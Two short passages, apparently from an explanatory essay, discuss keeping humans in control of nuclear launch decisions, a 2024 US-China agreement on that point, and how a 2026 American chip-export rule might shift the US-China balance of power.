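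Keeping people in charge of nuclear launch decisions makes an accidental war less likely, but it does not rule out a preventive attack, which people would choose to launch. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that the risk of AI control has since come up at the United Nations, in Congress and at several summits between the two countries. In early 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, partly because of this risk.

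The clearest American step of 2026 affecting the balance of power was the November rule on chips in data centres abroad. If the rule lengthens China's lag, it makes a sudden American lead somewhat more likely. It may also delay when Chinese developers could threaten the United States. Under the bargaining account, Beijing would care less about why Washington adopted the rule than about whether it could trust Washington with the resulting lead.
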